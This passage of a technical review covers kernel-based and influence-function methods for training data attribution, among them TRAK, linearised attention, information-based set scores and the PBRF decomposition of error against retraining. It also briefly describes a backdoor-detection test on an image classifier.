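However, a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee similar influence. Suppose two kernels have the same two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 in one and 100 and 2 in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.99995, but their inverses differ by a factor of two along the second eigenvector. Cosine similarity mostly reflects large eigenvalues, while the inverse in the removal formula gives more weight to small ones.

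Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid the inverse because they use the kernel to choose additional training data, not to estimate the effect of removals. They rank each candidate by its average kernel value with 1,000 examples from the target domain. Adding 9,000 selected examples improved average scores by 8.7 points for the Llama model and 5.1 for the Qwen model. Fine-tuning on the domain examples alone improved them by less than one point. These results are good evidence that the kernel identifies useful data, but the experiment didn't test the size of each example's effect.

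*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) reports a proof that the kernel stays stable when sufficiently wide pretrained transformers are fine-tuned. Like the theorem by Malladi and colleagues, the result concerns large widths and doesn't establish that a particular model is wide enough.

### Forcing a network to stay close

Instead of hoping that fine-tuning stays near the kernel regime, one can add a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, analyse this for squared loss. With a constant penalty of strength $\lambda$, they bound the movement of the parameters by

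$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\le 2L_f\,\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\rVert\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $L_f$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the parameters. Without a penalty, the last factor becomes $t$ and the bound grows for as long as training continues. With one, it never exceeds $1/\lambda$, so doubling the penalty halves the maximum distance that the bound allows.

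Their bound on the difference between the fine-tuned and linearised models' outputs is weaker. It grows with training time even under a strong penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the outputs will be close after long training.

A strong penalty also stops the model from adapting. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues warn that this can hurt fine-tuning performance, citing their results with $\lambda=50$. Sun and Valaee's network for telling 3s from 8s showed the same trade-off. The penalty could therefore make kernel influence more accurate but the model worse. This may be acceptable if accurate data removal is a requirement from the start, but it doesn't help explain a network already trained without the penalty.

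### Linearised attention

The strongest claim against kernel behaviour in transformers comes from Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. The usual softmax weights are hard to analyse, so Minoza and colleagues study a simplified version with no trainable weights:

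$$f^{\text{att}}(X)=XX^\top X.$$

Each row of $X$ is a training image scaled to length one. The transformation replaces image $x_i$ with $\sum_k(x_i^\top x_k)x_k$, the sum of all the training images, each weighted by its similarity to $x_i$. A two-layer ReLU network like Zhang and Zhang's then takes the result as input.

The original images have the matrix of inner products $G=XX^\top$. After the attention step, the matrix is

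$$(XX^\top X)(XX^\top X)^\top=G^3.$$

Cubing a matrix cubes its eigenvalues, so it also cubes the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one. If that ratio is 10 before attention, it is 1,000 afterwards. From this, Minoza and colleagues derive that the finite network's kernel approaches its infinite-width limit only at a width of order

$$m\gtrsim\kappa^6\,n\log n.$$

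The measured value of $\kappa$ was about 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10. With 60,000 and 50,000 training images, the formula gives widths above $10^{24}$ and $10^{29}$. GPT-3, by comparison, has a width of 12,288.

These numbers don't show that smaller widths must fail. The argument relies on the matrix Bernstein inequality, which gives an upper limit on how far a random matrix is likely to be from its average, so it can only show that a certain width is enough. Minoza and colleagues also give a requirement of order $\kappa^2n\log n$ for the ReLU network without attention. On MNIST, this is about $10^{12}$, which is also far beyond any practical width, yet they treat that network as convergent. Zhang and Zhang's kernel matched retraining well at 80,000 hidden units, although their theorem requires more than $10^{22}$.

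The measurements are also mixed. Minoza and colleagues trained networks of different widths and measured the distance between each network's outputs and those of the infinite-width kernel.

| Data and network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU only | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU only | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
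| CIFAR-10, with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The distance falls with width for the ReLU networks, while for the networks with attention it is larger at width 4,096 than at width 16. This supports the claim that attention changes how the network behaves as it gets wider. But on CIFAR-10 the network with attention is closer to its kernel than the ReLU network is to its own at every width in the table. The cosine distance between the finite-width and infinite-width kernels also falls with width for linearised attention. Minoza and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvectors converging while the eigenvalues remain far too large.

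### Influence that changes sign

Minoza and colleagues then tested influence malleability, their term for how easily influence scores change when someone alters the training data. They took the 10% of training images with the highest positive influence, those that helped most with a test prediction, and altered them in ways designed to mislead the network, changing no pixel by more than 0.03. The table shows the flip rate, the share of these images whose influence changed from helpful to harmful, for their 40-step attack.

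| Data | ReLU only | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| MNIST, two classes | 8.4% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 15.5% | 14.0% |

In their summary, flip rates are two to nine times as high with attention. The gap is large in three of the four settings but absent for cars and planes from CIFAR-10. They attribute its absence to a lower condition number for those two classes. Training the ReLU network on adversarially altered images also raised its flip rate, from 3.3% to 43.4% on MNIST, so attention isn't the only cause of high flip rates.

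We can't easily tell what these flips imply about a transformer. In a language model, attention combines tokens within one sequence, while here it combines every image in the training set. So $G$ describes similarities between training examples, and its condition number doesn't measure token similarities inside a sequence. Minoza and colleagues extend their width argument to attention with trainable projections, but that attention still runs over the training set.

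This design also complicates removal, because removing an image from both the training set and the attention step changes the inputs that represent all the other images. The kernel removal formula would miss this effect, since it deletes one row and column and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

Minoza and colleagues computed the influence scores using the removal formula with the finite network's empirical kernel, and did not check them by retraining. They correctly point out that this kernel is well defined even when the network is not near its infinite-width limit, but that doesn't make the scores accurate. A sign flip could be correct because the network really would depend on the altered image in a different way, or it could be an error of the formula.

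Softmax attention, by contrast, assigned almost equal weight to every image when applied across the training set, turning each one into nearly the same average. The kernel then had only one non-zero eigenvalue and appeared to match its infinite-width limit at every width. Minoza and colleagues rightly reject this as evidence of convergence, but their experiments therefore don't include a working softmax attention network.

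### What EK-FAC and TRAK assume

Minoza and colleagues argue that their result undermines EK-FAC and TRAK on transformers because both methods assume that the kernel approximation holds throughout training. They overstate what the methods assume. EK-FAC approximates curvature at the trained parameters, and Grosse and colleagues interpret its result as a small adjustment to the finished network. TRAK also linearises networks at their trained parameters. Neither method uses the kernel at initialisation, so the kernel can change a great deal during training without invalidating either calculation.

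To predict the effect of retraining from scratch, a method that linearises only at the end still has to assume that the network trained without the example has similar gradients to the original network, and that their parameters are close enough for a linear approximation. This assumption is weaker than lazy training, but it fails for the four-weight network. The results of Fort and colleagues also give some reason to doubt it, since the early epochs have a lasting effect on the kernel.

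One image among 50,000 probably changes the final kernel very little, but its effect on most predictions is also small, so the change in the kernel could still account for a large part of that effect.

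## Computing tangent-kernel influence for large networks

Holding a trained network's kernel fixed requires computing it first. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten classes, the full empirical kernel takes up about a terabyte even at 32-bit precision.

| What to store for 50,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full kernel, ten outputs | 1 terabyte |
| Kernel for a single output | 10 gigabytes |
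| Gradients of a single output, 11 million parameters | 2.2 terabytes |
| The same gradients, compressed to 4,096 numbers each | 0.8 gigabytes |

Using a single output makes the kernel a hundred times smaller, but its size still grows with the square of the number of images, so a million images would need 4 terabytes. Storage for compressed gradients grows linearly and would take 16 gigabytes for the same million images.

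TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), developed by Park and colleagues, uses a single output and compressed gradients. The "after kernel" is the empirical tangent kernel after training.

### Random projection

To compress a gradient $g$ with $p$ entries, multiply it by a $p\times k$ matrix $P$ of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution:

$$\phi=P^\top g.$$

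Each of the $k$ entries of $\phi$ is a random weighted sum of all the entries of $g$. The inner product of two compressed gradients, divided by $k$, is on average equal to that of the originals, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2\lVert g'\rVert^2+(g^\top g')^2}{k}}.$$

For two perpendicular unit gradients and $k=4{,}096$, the standard error of the estimated inner product is $1/64$, or about 0.016. This error is small relative to an inner product of 0.5, but one of 0.005 can't be distinguished from noise. The error doesn't depend on $p$, so 4,096 numbers preserve inner products equally well whether the network has a million parameters or a billion.

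Park and colleagues justify the projection with the equation for gradient descent in very small steps, where the training outputs depend on the gradients only through their inner products. Preserving the inner products therefore preserves the path of training if the gradients stay fixed. But accurate inner products don't guarantee accurate influence values, because an influence estimate also inverts a matrix built from the projected gradients.

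The random matrix $P$ is also hard to store, since it would take up more than a terabyte for 300 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions. Park and colleagues' code generates its entries as needed, without storing them. This ran over 200 times faster than generating and storing the matrix one block at a time.

### From a classifier to a logistic regression

TRAK first needs a single number to describe the network's output on each example. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, this number is

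$$f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 0.5 gives 0, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.99 gives 4.6. With this choice, the cross-entropy loss depends on $f$ alone:

$$-\log p=\log(1+e^{-f}).$$

This is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, however many classes the original task has. Malladi and colleagues instead split a task with $c$ classes into $c^2$ two-class tasks, which would mean a million tasks for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

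The same idea works for other kinds of models. For a language model that fills in masked words, Park and colleagues sum $f$ over the masked tokens. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they sum two terms, one for choosing the right caption for an image and one for choosing the right image for a caption.

TRAK then linearises $f$ around the trained parameters, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, with a fixed offset for each example. It approximates only the network and keeps the loss as an exact function of $f$, because the loss curves strongly in $f$ and linearising it, though simpler, would miss that curvature.

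The random projection reduces the regression to a manageable size. Park and colleagues projected to 4,000 dimensions for classifying cats and dogs, 15,000 for ImageNet and 20,000 for CIFAR-10.

### The formula and the terms it drops

Logistic regression has a standard one-step estimate of the effect of leaving out an example, which includes the leverage correction. Put the compressed training gradients into the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and let $R$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. The estimated change in the output on $z$ due to example $i$ is

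$$\frac{\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i),\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i.$$

A positive value means that the example raises the output for the correct class. The practical version of TRAK drops both $R$ and the denominator:

$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Park and colleagues tested the effect of each term on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), using classifiers for cats and dogs and 2,000 dimensions.

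| Version of the formula | LDS |
|---|---|
| Practical version | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With $R$ | 0.403 |
| With $R$ and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| Without the factor $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters by far the most. Without it, the score is little more than an inner product of gradients. Including $R$ lowers the LDS, which is surprising because the derivation calls for it. $R$ may lower the LDS because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is close to zero for every image the network classifies confidently, so a few uncertain images would dominate the matrix.

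Dropping $R$ also changes the size of the scores. If the network assigned a probability of 0.99 to the correct class of every training image, $R$ would be about 0.01 times the identity matrix, and leaving it out would make every score about 100 times smaller. So the practical score can rank examples, but it doesn't estimate how much the output would change.

The LDS gives only weak evidence that the leverage correction is unnecessary. With 10,000 images of cats and dogs and 2,000 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.2. Correcting for it would raise a typical score by a quarter, but multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't affect a rank correlation. Leverage matters most for an isolated image, but the LDS adds up the scores of thousands of images at a time, so an error in one score barely affects the result.

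### Why TRAK belongs to both families

Without the projection, and with a small amount of damping $\lambda$, the identity between the Gauss-Newton and kernel matrices gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(z)^\top(J^\top J+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(z_i)=k(z)^\top q_i=\alpha_i(z),$$

where $q_i$ is again the $i$-th column of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. So the practical TRAK score is $\alpha_i(z)\,(1-p_i)$. The first factor is the sensitivity of a kernel ridge regression to the label of example $i$, computed with the trained network's kernel. The second is the network's remaining error on that example. An influence function for squared loss with the Gauss-Newton matrix has the same form, and Park and colleagues themselves note that one can derive their single-model score as an influence function.

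TRAK can also be run with gradients from the last layer only, which is almost the same calculation as an influence function for that layer. On QNLI, this version and the last-layer influence function both had an LDS of about 0.19, while TRAK with gradients from all layers reached 0.59. The improvement therefore came from using gradients from all layers, not from replacing a Hessian with a kernel.

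Park and colleagues use no damping. They regard the projection as a form of regularisation, and $\Phi^\top\Phi$ can usually be inverted when the projected gradients have fewer dimensions than there are training examples. Others do add damping. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies TRAK to diffusion models with a regularisation constant to keep the inversion stable.

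TRAK's scores include the factor $1-p_i$, so they are close to zero for examples that the network fits almost perfectly. Influence functions have the same weakness.

### Averaging over models and thresholding

TRAK is not very accurate when computed from a single model. On cats and dogs, its LDS was 0.096 with one model and about 0.5 when averaged over 100. Park and colleagues train each model on a random half of the data and give each its own projection matrix. They average the errors $1-p_i$ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiply the two averages. Averaging the finished scores instead lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.416.

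Training on random halves of the data makes the score estimate an example's average effect across many random subsets, not its effect on a model trained on all the data. The difference is largest for duplicates. If a training image has an exact copy, removing one of the two from the full dataset changes very little. But about half of the random subsets that contain the image lack the copy, and in those subsets removing the image can matter.

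TRAK also computes each model's error on every training example, including those the model didn't train on. The kernel removal formula multiplies $\alpha_i$ by the error of a model that never saw the example, and about half of the errors in TRAK's average come from such models. This may partly make up for the missing leverage correction, but Park and colleagues found that using all the examples was only marginally better than using just the half each model trained on.

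Averaging all the models' kernels into one before applying the formula gave an LDS of only 0.120. A set of separate kernel models therefore describes the trained networks much better than one average kernel does, which fits Fort and colleagues' finding that the final kernel varies between training runs.

Training 100 models is practical for small networks but not for large ones, so Park and colleagues looked for ways to train less. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. They also tried stopping training early, using 100 models and 1,000 dimensions.

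| Epochs before stopping | LDS | Share of the LDS after 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.204 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 86% |
| 15 | 0.293 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.308 | 100% |

The kernel becomes more useful for attribution as the network learns its features, which is evidence against using a kernel from very early in training.

The last step is soft thresholding. It moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount $c$ and sets scores smaller than $c$ to zero:

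$$\tau_i\ \mapsto\ \operatorname{sign}(\tau_i)\,\max(|\tau_i|-c,\,0).$$

This removes noise if each prediction depends on only a few training examples. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks. For ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training images per class, Park and colleagues kept 1,000 scores for each test image.

In total, TRAK requires training the models and computing one gradient per example for each model. For 20 CIFAR-10 models, this took about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU.

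### The error of each step

TRAK makes several successive approximations, and testing only the final scores doesn't show which of them causes the errors. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse the linearisation, the leave-one-out formula and the projection separately. They study the full formula for one trained model, including $R$ and the leverage denominator.

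They compare two extreme cases, a related case in which the test point is identical to the removed training point, and an unrelated case in which it is independent of the training data. Their theory assumes that a model of the same form, with true parameters $\beta^\star$, generated the data. The table shows how influence and error depend on the number of examples $n$, parameters $d$ and projected dimensions $k$, ignoring slowly growing factors.

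| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert/n$ |
| Error from linearisation | $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert/n$ |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2/n^{3/2}$ | $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert/n^{3/2}$ |
| Estimate after projection | $(\lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2/n)\,(k/d)$ | $(\lVert\beta^\star\rVert/n)\sqrt{k/d}$ |

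The error from linearisation can be as large as the influence itself, so the size of the estimate is unreliable even before the projection. But linearisation still separates strong influences from weak ones, because the related estimates stay larger than the unrelated ones by a factor of about $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert$, which is large in the setting Tong and colleagues consider. The leave-one-out formula adds an error smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is negligible in a large dataset.

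The projection shrinks influences between related examples more than those between unrelated ones. Leverages add up to the number of dimensions, so keeping a tenth of the dimensions cuts the average leverage to a tenth, and an example's influence on itself falls with its leverage. For an unrelated pair, the estimate is a sum of terms with random signs. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of terms, so it falls only to about a third.

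To distinguish the two cases, $k$ must be much larger than $d/\lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2$. This condition is hard to use for choosing $k$ because $\beta^\star$ is unknown for a real network.

Tong and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with three classes, 100 features and 200 parameters. For each step, they divided the 5th percentile of the related influences by the 95th percentile of the unrelated ones. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap.

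| Estimate | Weak related influence | Strong unrelated influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, 75% of dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, 50% | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, 25% | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, 10% | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

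Linearisation made the influences in the table 60 to 80% too large, but most of the separation remained. With a tenth of the dimensions, the strong unrelated influence was more than twice the weak related one. A check on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results.

In this analysis, using a one-step formula instead of refitting the linearised model is harmless. Tong and colleagues keep the leverage denominator, and this result doesn't justify dropping it.

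It is also unclear how much projection a large network can tolerate. The main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, and Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of the opposite case. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so 15,000 dimensions is about 0.1% of that, far below the 10% at which the simulation broke down. But the gradients of $n$ examples span at most $n$ dimensions and often lie close to a subspace with far fewer, so comparing $k$ with the number of parameters probably exaggerates the damage from projection.

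Averaging over models should also help. Each model has its own random projection, so the noise in the scores for unrelated examples partly cancels, while the scores for related examples keep the same sign. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' results. As they increased the number of dimensions, the LDS first rose and then fell, and the best number of dimensions was higher when they averaged over more models.

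Most comparisons that matter in practice fall between these two extremes. A misread 7, for example, is rarely identical to a training image, but it isn't independent of the other 7s. Tong and colleagues argue that as the correlation between two inputs falls, influence and error both shrink in proportion, so TRAK should still pick out strongly related examples. However, its ranking can differ a lot from the true one, especially among examples with similar influence.

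### Importance times similarity

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, describe a broader class of methods that includes both families. They start from properties that an attribution should have. One is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. They prove that an attribution has five such properties exactly when it has the form

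$$a_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

where $a_i$ is the importance of the training example, which is the same for every test input, and $k$ is a kernel.

An influence function has this form, with the loss derivative as the importance and $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(x)$ as the kernel. The kernel removal formula for a change in output also has this form, with the leave-one-out error as the importance. Using the plain tangent kernel takes less compute because it avoids the inverse, but it leaves out indirect effects between training examples. In the two-image example, it would miss the effect of the second image, which was perpendicular to the test image but still influenced the prediction.

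Tsai and colleagues compare three ways to calculate $a_i$. The first fits a kernel model to the network's outputs. The second uses the derivative of the loss at the end of training. The third, which they call tracking, adds up the loss derivatives at each step where the example appeared in a batch. Tracking avoids the near-zero derivatives of a well-fitted network, but it requires recording the loss derivatives during training.

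They trained small convolutional networks on two-class tasks, then removed up to 10% of the training data, starting with the examples that seemed most harmful to a prediction, and retrained. The table shows how much the model's score for that prediction rose on average when they used tracking, so higher is better.

| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
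| Tangent kernel at initialisation | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Tangent kernel after training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence function kernel | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The trained tangent kernel clearly outperformed the initial one on CIFAR-10 and both text tasks. The influence function kernel scored slightly higher than the trained tangent kernel on CIFAR-10, but their confidence intervals overlap. The influence function kernel's poor results on text are weak evidence against the inverse Hessian, because Tsai and colleagues computed it for only the last layer on those tasks, while the tangent kernel used every layer.

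The choice of importance measure also affected the scores. With the trained tangent kernel on CIFAR-10, tracking scored 3.26, the final loss derivative 2.81 and the fitted kernel model 2.27. Fitting the kernel model took too much computation on the text tasks.

### Scoring sets by the information they provide

Adding up separate scores can badly misjudge a set of similar examples. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole sets instead. They replace the network with a Gaussian process, a model that gives a variance as well as a prediction, and use the trained network's tangent kernel. Its variance at a test input $x$ is

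$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k(x)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k(x),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels and has the same role as the penalty $\lambda$ in kernel ridge regression. Removing a set $S$ from the training data raises the variance to $v_{-S}(x)$. The information lost, in units called nats, is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{v_{-S}(x)}{v(x)}.$$

Suppose that the test image and two training images are identical, every kernel value is 1, and $\sigma^2=0.1$. Removing one training image loses 0.32 nats of information, because the other still provides nearly the same information. Removing both loses 1.52 nats, more than twice the sum of their separate scores.

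Information loss doesn't depend on the labels. By the rank-one removal formula, removing a single example $i$ raises the variance at $x$ by $\alpha_i(x)^2/Q_{ii}$, where $Q=(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$. The change in the prediction also contains $\alpha_i(x)$, but multiplied by the error on the example's label. Information loss therefore can't be used to distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, and an image of a 7 gets the same score whether or not its label is correct. One advantage is that the score doesn't vanish when the network fits its training data perfectly.

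Finding the set with the greatest information loss would require checking a huge number of combinations. Tailor and colleagues therefore also use information gain, which measures how much a set would reduce the uncertainty if it were the only training data. A set built greedily, by adding the most informative example at each step, is guaranteed to have at least 63% of the highest possible information gain.

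With a further approximation, each step becomes a search for the compressed gradient whose squared inner product with a query vector is largest. After each choice, the method removes from the query the part that the chosen examples already explain. A vector database can do this kind of search quickly even for a very large dataset. For CIFAR-10, the 4,096-dimensional gradients take up the same 0.8 gigabytes as before.

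Information gain matches information loss when the assumed noise is large. In that limit, both give the highest scores to the examples with the largest squared kernel values. They agree partly because both leave out the indirect effects that make the inverse matrix useful.

Tailor and colleagues tested the scores on a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor. They added a small pattern to 50 training images from each class and changed their labels. For a test image with the same pattern, they counted how many of the 50 relevant training images each method ranked in its top 50. Information loss ranked all of them there, compared with 5.8% for EK-FAC and 0.9% for TRAK. But similarity of last-layer activations reached 98.5%, so this test mostly measures how well a method finds similar images. The network had also learned the backdoor almost perfectly, which would leave the poisoned images with small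 loss gradients and may partly explain the low scores of EK-FAC and TRAK.

They also removed the top-ranked training images of the same class as a test image, retrained, and checked whether the new model misclassified the test image. The information scores did better than TRAK and EK-FAC on Fashion-MNIST, but TRAK did nearly as well on CIFAR-10. For BERT on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, EK-FAC tended to do best when they removed few examples. All the methods used only the final trained model, which puts TRAK at a disadvantage because much of its accuracy comes from averaging over models.

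## How the two approaches compare with actual retraining

Researchers check an influence estimate by retraining the network without the training example and measuring what changes. They can retrain in more than one way, and the choice can determine which estimate looks accurate.

### Cold starts and warm starts

The linear model $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ has two weights, which start at zero and have no penalty. Its training examples are $x=(1,0)$ and $x=(0,1)$, both with label 1, so training ends at $\theta=(1,1)$. Without the second example, retraining from the initial weights (a cold start) gives $\theta=(1,0)$, and the prediction at $(0,1)$ falls from 1 to 0. Continuing from the trained weights (a warm start) changes nothing, because the model already fits the remaining example.

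The kernel removal formula exactly matches the result of cold-start retraining, since kernel regression describes training from the initial weights. The influence function exactly matches the warm-start result, because the removed example's loss gradient is zero at $\theta=(1,1)$. Each estimate is completely wrong for the other kind of retraining.

### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues divide the gap between an influence estimate and cold-start retraining into five parts. Each part is the distance between two ways of removing a training example.

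| Part | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the initial weights or from the trained weights |
| Proximity gap | Warm-start retraining without or with a penalty on distance from the trained weights |
| Non-convergence gap | Penalised retraining towards the training labels or towards the trained network's own predictions |
| Linearisation error | The last of these for the full network or for its linearised version |
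| Solver error | The exact solution for the linearised version or LiSSA's approximation of it |

The proximity penalty has the same strength $\lambda$ as the damping in the influence function. The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If training then continues without one example, the network also gets better at fitting all the others, which has nothing to do with the removal. To exclude this effect, Bae, Ng and colleagues replace each example's loss with a Bregman divergence:

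$$D_j(f)=\ell(f,y_j)-\ell(f_j^s,y_j)-\nabla_f\ell(f_j^s,y_j)^\top(f-f_j^s),$$

where $f_j^s$ is the trained network's output on example $j$. The divergence is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the current output. For a convex loss it is never negative, and it is zero if the output stays the same. For squared loss it equals $\tfrac12(f-f_j^s)^2$. For two-class cross-entropy, changing a predicted probability from 90% to 50% costs 0.37, whichever label is correct.

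The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is then

$$r(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j\big(f(x_j;\theta)\big)+\epsilon L(z_i,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

with $\epsilon=-1/n$ for a removal. As in the squared-loss version, linearising the network and approximating the loss to second order gives the damped Gauss-Newton influence function. So if the PBRF is the target, only the last two parts in the table count as errors.

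Bae, Ng and colleagues measured the five parts by deleting 20 random training examples from each dataset, one at a time, and recording the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training set.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
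| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The sizes can't be compared between rows because the models have different numbers of outputs. In each neural network's row, the first three parts together are much larger than the last two. The transformer, which trained for only ten epochs, had its largest gap from non-convergence.

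The solver still matters, since Wang, Nguyen and colleagues predicted retraining much better by solving the same equation more accurately. Deleting one image from MNIST can't plausibly move ResNet-20's outputs by 4.4 on average, so most of its warm-start gap probably comes from the two runs ending at different solutions. The effect of the image itself may be no larger than the solver error, which would explain why a more accurate solution helped.

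The correlations show the same pattern. For MNIST, the table gives the Spearman correlation between the test-loss changes the influence function predicted and the changes under each of three targets.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
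| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.23, so none of the cold-start values differs clearly from zero. (An appendix to the paper gives 0.91, not 0.99, for the fully connected network and the PBRF.)

Bae, Ng and colleagues also tested how much of the disagreement comes from extra training. They continued training fully connected networks twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracted one result from the other. On MNIST, this raised the Spearman correlation with influence estimates from −0.14 for an ordinary warm start to 0.53. On the other three datasets, the correlation rose from a range of 0.24–0.57 to a range of 0.52–0.75. Koh and Liang measured the effect of removing examples by continuing training, as did Basu and colleagues, so extra training may have distorted some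 of their comparisons too.

The five parts of the discrepancy also vary differently with network width, weight decay and damping. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, as expected if they train more lazily. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the influence function estimated its target more accurately, but that target was further from the result of retraining.

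### Is the PBRF a useful target?

Bae, Ng and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, and that the PBRF is good enough for many practical purposes. In one test, they gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST training images. When they ranked the images by self-influence under the PBRF, the first 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images.

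Many researchers have accepted this position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their internal activations, uses the PBRF to justify using the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

The PBRF does not measure the effect of retraining, which is what people usually want to know. A company that must delete a customer's record, or a developer choosing data for the next model, needs to know what a model trained without that data would do. The PBRF starts from a network already trained on the example, so it would miss the effect entirely in the four-weight network that learned to ignore one of its inputs.

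High correlations with the PBRF show that the linearisation and the solver work, but they are also weaker evidence of agreement with retraining than they seem, because the PBRF already includes the damping and local starting point that make influence functions differ from retraining. The test with mislabelled images is also inconclusive, since Schioppa and colleagues detected such images at least as well with gradient products that use no curvature.

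I think the PBRF is a sensible target for editing a finished model, because the edit also starts from the trained weights. If the goal is to know what would have happened without the example, the PBRF is a substitute that needs to be checked against retraining.

### Why single removals are hard to measure

Checking influence estimates against retraining is difficult because the results vary with the random seed. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Nguyen and others, who found that the noise from retraining often hides the effect of removing one example.

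Variation between seeds can make the effect of removing one image hard to measure by retraining. Suppose that removing the image changes an output by 0.001, and that the output varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take 20,000 runs with the image and 20,000 without it to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.001, which is still as large as the effect itself.

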